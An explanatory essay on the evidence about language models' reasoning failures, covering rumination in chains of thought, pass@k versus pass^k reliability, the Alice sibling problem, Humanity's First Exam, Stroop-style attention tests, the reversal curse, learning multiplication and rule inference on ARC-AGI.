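# Can language models reason reliably, reflect and think without a fixed end? The evidence on their reasoning failures

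## What does it mean for a language model to reason, reflect or ruminate?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use it to write letters and summaries, and now also mathematical proofs and working programs. Whether producing such text ever amounts to reasoning has long been disputed. The evidence is mixed, because the models do some very hard tasks well and make mistakes on some very easy ones. Interpreting this evidence requires a few terms, most of which follow from how the models work.

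### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Software splits the input into tokens and replaces each one with an identifying number, and the network processes those numbers. A common word is typically a single token, so the model doesn't receive its letters separately, and how it handles the word's spelling depends on what it learned about that token in training.

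One run of the network is called a forward pass. The numbers go in, pass through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic, and come out as a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A program then picks one token. It may take the most probable, but often it draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is why the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The number of layers is the same whether the next token completes "two plus two is" or a difficult proof.

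The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. It holds the user's question, any accompanying instructions and documents, and everything the model has written so far. Whatever the model writes, including any mistakes, becomes part of its input for the tokens that follow.

What the layers compute depends on the weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that it activates 37 billion of them at a time. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a model that finds a clever method in one conversation has it only while the text describing it remains in the context window. The next user gets the same network as before, and the method carries over only if someone saves the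 text and feeds it back in.

Because a single pass has a fixed depth, a model has to work through a long calculation in the text it writes. The intermediate text it writes before its answer is its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. A longer chain uses more test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like one. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it states what actually determined the answer.

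### Reasoning, reflection and rumination

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), describes human reasoning broadly as drawing conclusions and making decisions from what one knows. It separates formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules as in logic, mathematics and code, from informal reasoning, which covers everyday intuition and social life. A further category, embodied reasoning, covers interaction with the physical world. Formal reasoning is the easiest to test because its answers are mostly right or wrong.

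That description would also fit a system that had memorised the answer, so a usable test must be stricter. A system reasons about a problem if its conclusion changes as it should when relevant facts change and is unaffected by irrelevant ones. For example, if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Carl is the shortest. If the second fact is reversed, so that Carl is taller than Ben, the answer must become Ben. Using different names should change only the name in the answer, and mentioning that Carl owns a red coat should change nothing. A system that has merely encountered this puzzle often may well solve the original and fail on the variants.

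The test measures only a model's output, because nobody yet has a general method for working out a large model's procedure from its weights. Song and colleagues call the models largely black boxes for this reason, and note that researchers usually judge reasoning by behaviour on carefully designed tasks. They leave open whether a model that behaves well reasons in a human-like way. Judging by behaviour seems a sensible place to start, but a system that passes every variant tried so far may still fail the next one.

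They define a reasoning failure broadly, as a response that departs significantly from the logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness one would expect, so a misremembered date would count. They also draw a more useful distinction between a model that plainly fails a task and one whose performance looks adequate but is unstable, so that a small change of wording makes it fail. Testing each question only once can easily miss that instability.

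A model reflects when it examines its own earlier steps, which may lead it to confirm or change them. A model can write "wait, let me check that" without examining anything, so the phrase doesn't prove that reflection took place. To test for reflection, an experimenter can give the model a worked solution with an error planted at a known step. A model that reflects should find the error, correct it and revise any later steps and the answer to match. It should also leave a correct solution alone. Without this second check, a model that changed every solution could appear good at finding errors.

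To ruminate is to keep returning to the same material. In ordinary English, the word can mean thinking a matter over at length or being unable to stop thinking about it, and both senses apply to machines. Rumination is productive if it uncovers something new, such as an error, a consequence or a different method, and unproductive if it only repeats earlier thinking.

Research on language models first used "rumination" in a sense closer to the unproductive one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of that model's chains of thought, applies the term to cases where R1 keeps checking an assumption it has already checked several times. In one example, the model starts by treating a group in the problem as a single unit, which is correct, but then keeps comparing this with other formulations in shorter and shorter cycles. Some later cycles open up a new approach (the study calls the longer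 ones "re-blooms"), but others only repeat approaches already examined, or take up something new and drop it almost at once.

The study defines a rumination rate, the frequency of redundant reconsiderations within a chain, and finds that harder mathematical problems go with more word-for-word repetition and a narrower vocabulary. It also notes that moderate rumination may serve as a check, while too much uses extra computation and sometimes lowers accuracy. Both measures are indirect. A model could restate the same idea in new words each time and score low on repetition, while a second pass through the same steps in the same words could catch an arithmetic slip. The link with difficulty doesn't show that rumination does harm, because hard problems would produce more wrong answers anyway. To tell the two senses apart, one has to check whether the answer, the method or the grounds for believing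 the answer changed after the model went back over its work. Checking a sum by a different route adds such grounds even if the total stays the same.

### Three meanings of an open-ended horizon

Claims that models can or cannot handle "open-ended" or "long-horizon" work may refer to quite different things.

Sometimes a reasoning task is long only because it has many steps, as when a model adds up ten thousand numbers. The steps are already decided, so the difficulty lies in carrying them out, which is called execution, rather than in planning them. An experimenter can lengthen the list to find the point at which accuracy breaks down. The experimenter can also check for self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its context window contains its own earlier errors.

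Reasoning can also mean working through a long task with a set goal, such as finding the fault in an unfamiliar program or building a working website. The model isn't given the steps, so it has to plan, try things and abandon some of them, but its result can be measured against the goal. Researchers commonly measure this ability by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated rate of success, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Proving an old conjecture is also this kind of task, however deep the mathematics, because the statement to be proved is fixed before the work begins.

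Thinking can also have no fixed end, as when someone works on a question for years, replaces it with a better one halfway through, and never settles it. A system doing this would have to choose what to work on, notice when a line of thought had stopped being productive, and keep what it had learned. Keeping what it learned is awkward for a model with fixed weights and a finite context window, because the knowledge has to be preserved as text. Unproductive rumination is also a greater danger here than in other kinds of thinking, because there is no final answer to end a loop.

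Success or failure in one of these senses is weak evidence about the others. A model that makes a mistake when adding the six-thousandth number might still complete a long programming project, where it can write a program to do the adding. Completing the project wouldn't show how the model would do without a goal, because it was working towards somebody else's goal throughout.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

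A model's pass@1 on a question is the probability that a single attempt is correct. If the model gets the question right on 96% of attempts, its pass@1 is 96%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct.

If the attempts are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely, both follow from the single-attempt probability p:

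pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.96, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.04⁴, or about one in 390,000, so at least one success is almost certain (99.9997%). The chance that all four succeed is 0.96⁴, or about 85%. The gap between the two measures widens with more attempts, because the chance that every attempt succeeds falls to 66% with ten attempts and to slightly below one half with seventeen.

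A language model can sometimes solve a problem that it can't solve reliably. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability ceiling, measured by pass@1 and pass@k, from a reliability floor, measured by pass^k. Most standard tests report the ceiling.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. Suppose two models both score 96% on a single try at a test of a hundred questions. The first has an independent 96% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. The second always gets the same ninety-six right and the same four wrong. Over four attempts per question, the first model has a pass@4 of nearly 100% and a pass^4 of 85%, while the second has 96% on both. The first model can answer every question but none of them reliably, whereas the second consistently fails on four. Single-attempt scores don't show this difference,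 and the two problems probably need different remedies.

The relevant measure depends on whether anything checks the model's answers. If a checker can discard the failures, the model needs to succeed only once, so pass@k is the right measure. If the answers are used repeatedly without being checked, pass^k is closer to what the user will experience.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he developed it with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. He steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of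 Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified it as correct in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because every step can be checked, failed attempts along the way take time and computation but do not weaken the result.

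The other fact is that several models from different companies get a question about a picture of a neon sign wrong. The question comes from the exam that Kelly and colleagues published four days after the proof. The task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, and the answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, answered every question correctly on all four attempts in 73.7% of the exam's groups of four related questions. This is not the internal version that worked on the proof. The exam's makers also built each group around a question that at least one of five recent models had already failed, so the exam is not a random sample of easy questions. The neon sign question also tests a model's vision at least as much as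 its reasoning.

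## Which simple problems do language models still get wrong?

Easy questions that language models get wrong don't stay good tests for long. Companies release better models every few months, and once a question becomes famous, it appears in later models' training text. Many of the best-known failures come from models that few people still use, so the date of each result matters as much as its size.

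### Siblings, bread rolls and letters

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) call this the "Alice in Wonderland" problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They first released it in May 2024. In general, if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, each brother has M + 1 sisters, provided that all the children share the same parents.

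The researchers made four versions by changing only N and M, never going above seven, and ran each at least thirty times for every model and style of instruction. Most models were right on fewer than 40% of attempts, and many were never right. The highest averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. A system that had worked out "M + 1" should do about equally well with any pair of small numbers.

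To check whether the models simply couldn't handle family relations or small sums, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had scored near zero on the original did well on all of these. The question about girls is the strongest control because it has the same answer as the original and also requires counting Alice. The models had failed to count Alice as one of her brother's sisters.

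Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, solved it nearly every time, even with Bob in place of Alice. But its accuracy collapsed on a very similar version involving both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not published before the model's release. They suspect that the original problem had leaked into the training data. To test whether leakage could have this effect, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Its accuracy on most of the four versions rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still did badly on the Alice-and-Bob version. This result makes their suspicion plausible but doesn't establish what was in Claude's training data.

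Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on less widely known versions of the problem, one about friends instead of siblings and two harder ones about extended families and circles of colleagues. Most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters got between 30% and 60% right on average, while much larger conventional models stayed below 20%. Reasoning training clearly helped, but most of the reasoning models still did far better on some of the six equivalent versions of the friends problem than on others, and high scores in competition mathematics did not reliably predict how well they would do. The table compares the friends problem with AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school students, and MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

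| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 90% | 53% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69% | 90% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73% | 94% | 0.3% |

The last model in the table learned from chains of thought written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. It seems to have learned enough to solve contest problems, but it fails almost completely on a question about who is friends with whom.

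OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were exceptions, averaging above 70% with only weak fluctuations, although the study's introduction lists o3-mini among the models that fluctuate strongly. Nezhurina and colleagues reply that they can't rule out leakage of the problems into undisclosed training data. That's true, but it makes the argument lopsided, because they treat failures as evidence of a deficit but may attribute successes to leakage. They also acknowledge that their variations aren't diverse enough. Their comparison with people rests on the judgement that adults, and arguably even children, find the problem easy.

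The study's main comparisons include no models from 2026, so they don't show whether current models' performance still fluctuates on new versions of the problem. Solving the original problem would now prove little, because it has been public for more than two years.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took a similar approach in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. In another variant, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, a problem might say that a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and that five of them are slightly burnt. The baker still made 65 rolls, and a model that answers 60 has probably subtracted the five because the numbers in word problems are usually needed for the answer.

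Researchers disagree about how much the template results show. Nezhurina and colleagues find no conclusive evidence in them that strong models break down on simple problems, and note that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the new versions well. A slightly lower score on new numbers might reflect some memorisation or just the occasional slip, but GPT-4's swing from nearly always right to nearly always wrong is much harder to dismiss. It is also unclear how easily an irrelevant clause misleads models of 2026. Song and colleagues list distracting information among the things that disrupt a model's reasoning, but the studies they collect tested models from 2025 or earlier.

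Miscounting letters is the most famous of these errors and probably the least informative about reasoning. A model asked how many times the letter e occurs in "bookkeeper" might receive the word as two tokens, "book" and "keeper", and would then have to find the three e's from what it learned in training about how those tokens are spelled. Writing the word out one letter at a time makes the task easier, since each letter then usually gets its own token and the model can keep a running count. A reasoning model can do this in its chain of thought.

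Tokenisation makes the question harder for a model than it looks, but it doesn't explain every wrong answer. If the model spells the word correctly in its own text and then counts two e's, the mistake is in the counting. It isn't clear how often models of 2026 still do this. Tokenisation also can't fully explain the failures on the neon sign question, because there the model has to read the letters from a picture.

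### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, a test that Google DeepMind published in November 2026, provides much better evidence on current models. Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that people had posted on X and Reddit after new models came out. They added public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions, which they used to distinguish 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a rule for rearranging symbols. They then wrote new questions so that none could have appeared in any model's training data.

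The finished exam has 544 prompts covering 20 skills. They are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations. Faisal describes the variations as changes to the wording, objects or layout that leave the underlying logic alone. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. The correct answer is four. The models had to answer without searching the web or running code. Google DeepMind has published only 112 of the prompts, to keep the answers out of future training data.

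Eighteen models were tested on the exam. On a single attempt, the top five got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family within four attempts. The main score, family pass^4, is much stricter because it requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

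Each model answered every prompt six times, so a family's score can fall between zero and one. Kelly and colleagues build on work by Yao and colleagues (2024), who estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no error. Six attempts make fifteen sets of four. If one attempt is wrong, only five of those sets avoid it, so this method would lower the prompt's score from 1 to one third.

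A fall from about 97% to 85.8% sounds like a serious loss of reliability, but sixteen answers give a model many chances to slip. Faisal gives Astra's score on a single attempt as 97.8%. If its errors were independent, it would get sixteen right in a row with probability

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

and so would pass about 70% of the families. It actually passed 92.4%. For the top five as a group, single-attempt scores of 96% to 98% would lead one to expect between 52% and 72%, and all of them did considerably better than that.

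Astra's errors must therefore cluster, and they cluster by family as well. Independent errors would spoil about 8.5% of families over just four answers, one to each prompt (0.978⁴ ≈ 0.915), but Astra lost only 7.6% over sixteen. Its wrong answers make up 2.2% of the total. Even if they all fell within 7.6% of the families, Astra would still be right about 71% of the time there, and more often if they were spread over more families. It is therefore completely reliable on most families, and usually right but sometimes wrong on a small number.

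Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can work when the model is usually right. It wouldn't have helped the older models on the versions of the sibling problem they struggled with, because Nezhurina and colleagues found that the most common answer to those versions was wrong.

Weaker models are much less consistent. The lowest scorer passed 18.6% of families on the strict measure, although it could solve nearly all of them within four attempts. Small differences between the top scores are less meaningful, because with only 136 families, chance alone could move a score like Astra's by up to four or five percentage points in either direction.

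### How hard are the exam's questions?

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues asked each of five models every candidate seed question four times and discarded any question that drew no wrong answers. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reviewers then checked that each remaining question was simple, that ordinary people could relate to it, and that a failure would look absurd, a criterion called "Shock Value".

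Because of this filter, a model that gets 3% of these prompts wrong may get far fewer wrong in everyday use, where nobody has removed the questions that every model can answer. However, the filter may have let through some seeds that the models nearly always get right. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 97% of the time, twenty independent attempts will still include at least one error about 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰).

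The choice of models for the filter may also have biased the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, questions that Gemini and Claude models had failed would be a little harder for their successors. The two best single-attempt scores that Faisal lists are both from OpenAI models. These may simply be the best models, but nobody outside Google DeepMind can easily check, because most of the prompts are private.

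Faisal reports that four people independently answered each of the exam's seed questions. On a single attempt they averaged 90.8%, below the 96% to 98% of the best models. This average probably overstates human performance, because the researchers had dropped the questions that two or more of the four people got wrong.

That doesn't make the models more reliable than people in the sense the exam measures. The exam gives no human score on family pass^4 to compare with the models' scores, and nobody seems to have asked a person the same four questions four times each. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only about 21% of the time. Human errors surely aren't independent, though. Someone who misreads a question once may misread it again, while someone who slips through boredom may get it right on another try. The exam does show that the best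 models make mistakes on questions most people can answer.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, these include misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). The exam has more prompts with an image (316) than prompts with text alone (228). Even allowing for this, prompts with an image led to wrong answers at least about twice as often as those without.

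A model that sees five mugs where there are four will give the wrong number however well it reasons. The errors that matter most for judging whether models can reason are among the remaining 27%, and the best models made few errors to begin with. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before answering helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the model had misread the picture.

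These weaknesses may not last. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reports that frontier models improved significantly on the exam in the preceding six months. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still fail. Adding these would keep the exam difficult but make scores on later editions hard to compare with scores on this one.

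### Failures of attention

Song and colleagues' survey classifies such errors by the type of reasoning involved and by the kind of failure. Fundamental failures come from how models are built and trained, and appear across many tasks. Other limitations affect a particular area of application, and robustness problems occur when a trivial change to the question changes the answer. These categories overlap, since the sibling problem is plainly a robustness problem but could well have a fundamental cause. Failures at long multiplication, or at reversing a learned fact, are more direct evidence about whether models learn rules.

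Models share some of the failures in the survey with people. Both can change their answer when someone rewords a choice, and both give too much weight to the first figure they see. Song and colleagues trace this partly to training text written by people with the same biases. In other cases models fall short of children. GPT-4 struggled with tests of understanding another person's beliefs, such as predicting what someone will expect to find in a mislabelled box. GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard tests but can still fail when the details change slightly.

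Song and colleagues count weak inhibitory control among the fundamental failures of language models. Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a habitual response when the situation calls for a different one. Psychologists have long measured it in people with the Stroop task, in which participants see the names of colours in coloured ink and have to name the colour of the ink. If the word "red" is in green ink, the right answer is "green". People are slower when the word and the ink colour differ, because reading is the stronger habit, but they usually answer correctly.

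*Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, a 2026 study by Patel, Wang and Fan in PNAS Nexus, tested language models on the Stroop task, using pictures of word lists of different lengths. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, accuracy on lists where the words and colours disagreed was about 60% with ten words and below 20% with forty. When only some of the words matched their colours, accuracy with forty words fell to zero. In the abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, Patel, Wang and Fan argue that the models lack an explicit mechanism for resolving conflicts between competing responses.

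When the researchers replaced each colour word with a row of X's of the same length, the models made no mistakes. They could evidently see the colours and keep their place in a list, so the words caused the interference. The interference was worse in longer lists, where the models named a smaller percentage of the colours correctly. If they had a fixed chance of making a mistake on each word, that percentage would have stayed roughly the same.

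A model can correctly identify a test and still make errors on it. The press release *AI fails classic attention test* shows a conversation from January 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instructions. The model correctly identified the picture as a Stroop test, then named the colours and got seven out of ten right.

The study provides only limited evidence about models of 2026. Its main tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, as TechRadar points out, were already out of date when the study appeared. A broader experiment also had milder results. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 108 models that accept images on three classic tasks of this kind, including more demanding versions, over 2,220 trials. They found that the models behaved much as people do when their mental resources are limited, and concluded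 that a limited form of human-like control may have emerged.

The format may account for part of the disagreement. With forty conflicting words in one picture, a model has to keep naming colours instead of reading words while its earlier answers accumulate in the context window. Showing a current model the same words one at a time, in separate conversations, would help separate the difficulty of suppressing reading from the difficulty of doing so throughout a long answer. If the model named nearly all of those colours correctly but still failed on the full list, the problem would be sustaining control over a long answer.

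## Can a language model learn a simple rule?

A language model can learn a rule in training, when a great many examples adjust its weights. It can also infer a rule from a few examples in its context window, or discover one by acting in an unfamiliar environment and seeing what changes. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. (Following a rule that someone has already stated is a separate ability, which becomes hard mainly when the task is long.)

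### Facts learned in one direction

If Daphne Barrington is the director of a film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. A person who learns the first fact doesn't have to learn the second separately. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same is true of language models.

Researchers invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them. They used GPT-4 to write names and descriptions, then paired these at random. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others. According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model that had learned "A is B" was no more likely to complete the prompt "B is" with A than with random words.

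This is less surprising given how models are trained. A model learns to predict what comes next, so a sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains it to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film. People have a milder form of this problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

The reversal curse concerns recall from the weights. If a user pastes the sentence about Barrington into the context window and asks who directed the film, a model can usually answer, as Berglund and colleagues point out. To reverse a fact stored in its weights, the model would first have to retrieve it, and the film's title doesn't trigger that retrieval. The curse is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason about text in front of it, but good evidence that training doesn't store facts in a form that can be retrieved from either direction.

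Different training reduces the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text. GLM got about 80% on a reversal task and Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues also explain that more text alone doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so a model may see them in only one order. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Someone using a current model would probably notice the problem only with obscure facts, if at all.

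### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication is a better test of rule learning, because the rule is short and there are far too many products to memorise. It is also harder than it looks, because a digit at one end of a number can affect the answer at the other end. For example, 3,333 × 3 is 9,999, but 3,334 × 3 is 10,002. Raising the last digit by one changes all four digits of the answer and adds a fifth.

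The carries cause this. Number the digits of the two factors from right to left, as a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. The total for column k of the answer is

sₖ = (the sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + cₖ₋₁

where cₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right. The last digit of sₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry, cₖ. When both factors have four digits, the fourth column from the right adds up four products and a carry that depends on all three columns before it. A model that writes its answer from left to right, without intermediate steps, has to take account of every carry before it writes the first digit.

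Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 got more than half of the products right when both factors had three digits, but hardly any when both had four. Some decline is natural, as it is for people, because longer problems have more steps in which to slip. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine products of single digits, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. But if a model that got half of the shorter problems right made independent slips at the same rate on the longer ones, it would still get about 29% of them right (0.5^(16/9)), far more than GPT-4 did.

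Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training set but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were piecing answers together from fragments of calculations in their training data. The errors fit this conclusion. Models often got the last digit right in an otherwise wrong answer, and that digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

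These results don't show whether the network is unable to carry out the method or whether training fails to find it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), by Bai and colleagues, answers this question for small versions of the transformer, the kind of network that nearly all language models use. The researchers compared a network that fails at multiplication with one that succeeds. They trained the first only on problems and their answers. They trained the second with written-out steps at first, then gradually removed the steps until it had to give the answer directly, a method called implicit chain of thought.

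Bai and colleagues then found that the successful network multiplies pairs of digits, stores the partial products at earlier positions in the text, and retrieves them to compute later digits of the answer. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, makes these long-range links, which the failing network lacks. The failing network's training had settled on a partial solution that small adjustments couldn't improve. When the researchers also trained a network to predict the running sum, it learned to multiply without being shown written-out steps. A transformer can therefore represent the method, but ordinary training on questions and answers doesn't teach it that method.

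*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the long-range links come from writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The last digit of 3,334 still affects the first digit of the answer, but its effect travels there one cell at a time. This is a good point about multiplication, but it is less help to a language model, which reads and writes in a line. Laying out the grid also solves part of the problem in advance.

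### Rough heuristics and an exact method

Even models that give correct answers may not be using the method taught in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined several language models as they solved short arithmetic problems and found a collection of heuristics spread over many neurons, the small units that make up a layer. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when dividing the answer by a particular number leaves a certain remainder. No single heuristic determines the answer, but together they often make the right number the most probable. This method can work well on familiar sums, but there is no obvious way to extend it to longer ones.

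Transformers can do better than this. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a small one on modular addition and described what it had learned. Modular addition works like a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two, but their clock had 113 positions. The network saw only some of the pairs of numbers in training. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After much longer training, it got the others right as well.

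From the weights, the researchers worked out how. The network turns each number into an angle, much as an hour hand does. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30°, so nine is 270° and five is 150°. They add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is two o'clock. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

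To choose an answer to a + b, the model scores each candidate c by adding several terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), each with a different frequency w. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A wrong answer can bring one term close to 1 but not all of them, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

The network had thus found an exact method that nobody had shown it. But it had only one task to learn, on a fixed set of 113 numbers, and it can't apply the method to any others. It also trained under a penalty on large weights, which discouraged it from memorising every pair. A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, for which a rough method may be good enough most of the time.

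### Planets without gravity

A network can even make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets and asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers reasoned that a model can generalize from a little new information in many ways, so how it generalizes reveals its assumptions. A model that had learned Newton's law should generalize about planets in a way that fits the forces between them.

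The transformer predicted the planets' paths very accurately but didn't learn the law behind them. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to fit the forces it predicted, they got one that made no physical sense. They also found that models that did better on this kind of probe did better when trained on new tasks that depend on the same underlying laws, so failing to learn the law has practical consequences.

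The transformer may not have needed gravity to predict the orbits. Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a description of the ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was still unclear. It examines inductive biases, the assumptions built into a network and its training, as a possible explanation. The network had trained only on orbits, whereas large language models have read Newton's law many times and can state it. The experiment shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a network has found the law behind them by itself.

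### Inferring a rule from a few examples

A model that has trouble learning multiplication from thousands of examples may still be able to infer a new rule from three examples in its context window. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, designed ARC-AGI, a series of tests for this ability.

A task in the first two versions consists of small coloured grids. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each grid has at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, and each task shows two to six pairs of "before" and "after" grids. In one task the coloured cells might fall to the bottom, and in another everything except the largest shape might disappear. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so a memorised answer doesn't help.

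For years, language models could hardly learn a simple rule. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that scores on the ARC-AGI-1 test took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the test's public practice tasks, but not on the tasks used to score it.

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, though people with no prior training solved all of them. In late 2025, ARC Prize reported that the top commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

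High scores on the first version don't require general ability. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter model on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation set with two attempts per task. Cognizant had built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the network, much as the small multiplication network needed its digits in a grid. The model scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so Opus 5's score on that benchmark is much better evidence than a high score on the first version that large models can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples.

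### Discovering the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 removes the examples. *Schema* (2026) reports that it consists of 135 simple video games, 25 of them public. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player receives one or more coloured grids of 64 × 64 cells at each turn, along with its progress and the available actions, which may include moving in a direction, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. It isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level, so it has to experiment. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

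The score rewards players who find out the rules quickly. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions a human baseline needed, h, with the number the player took, a:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

Later levels count for more. A model that completed every level but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean a model failed to work out the game.

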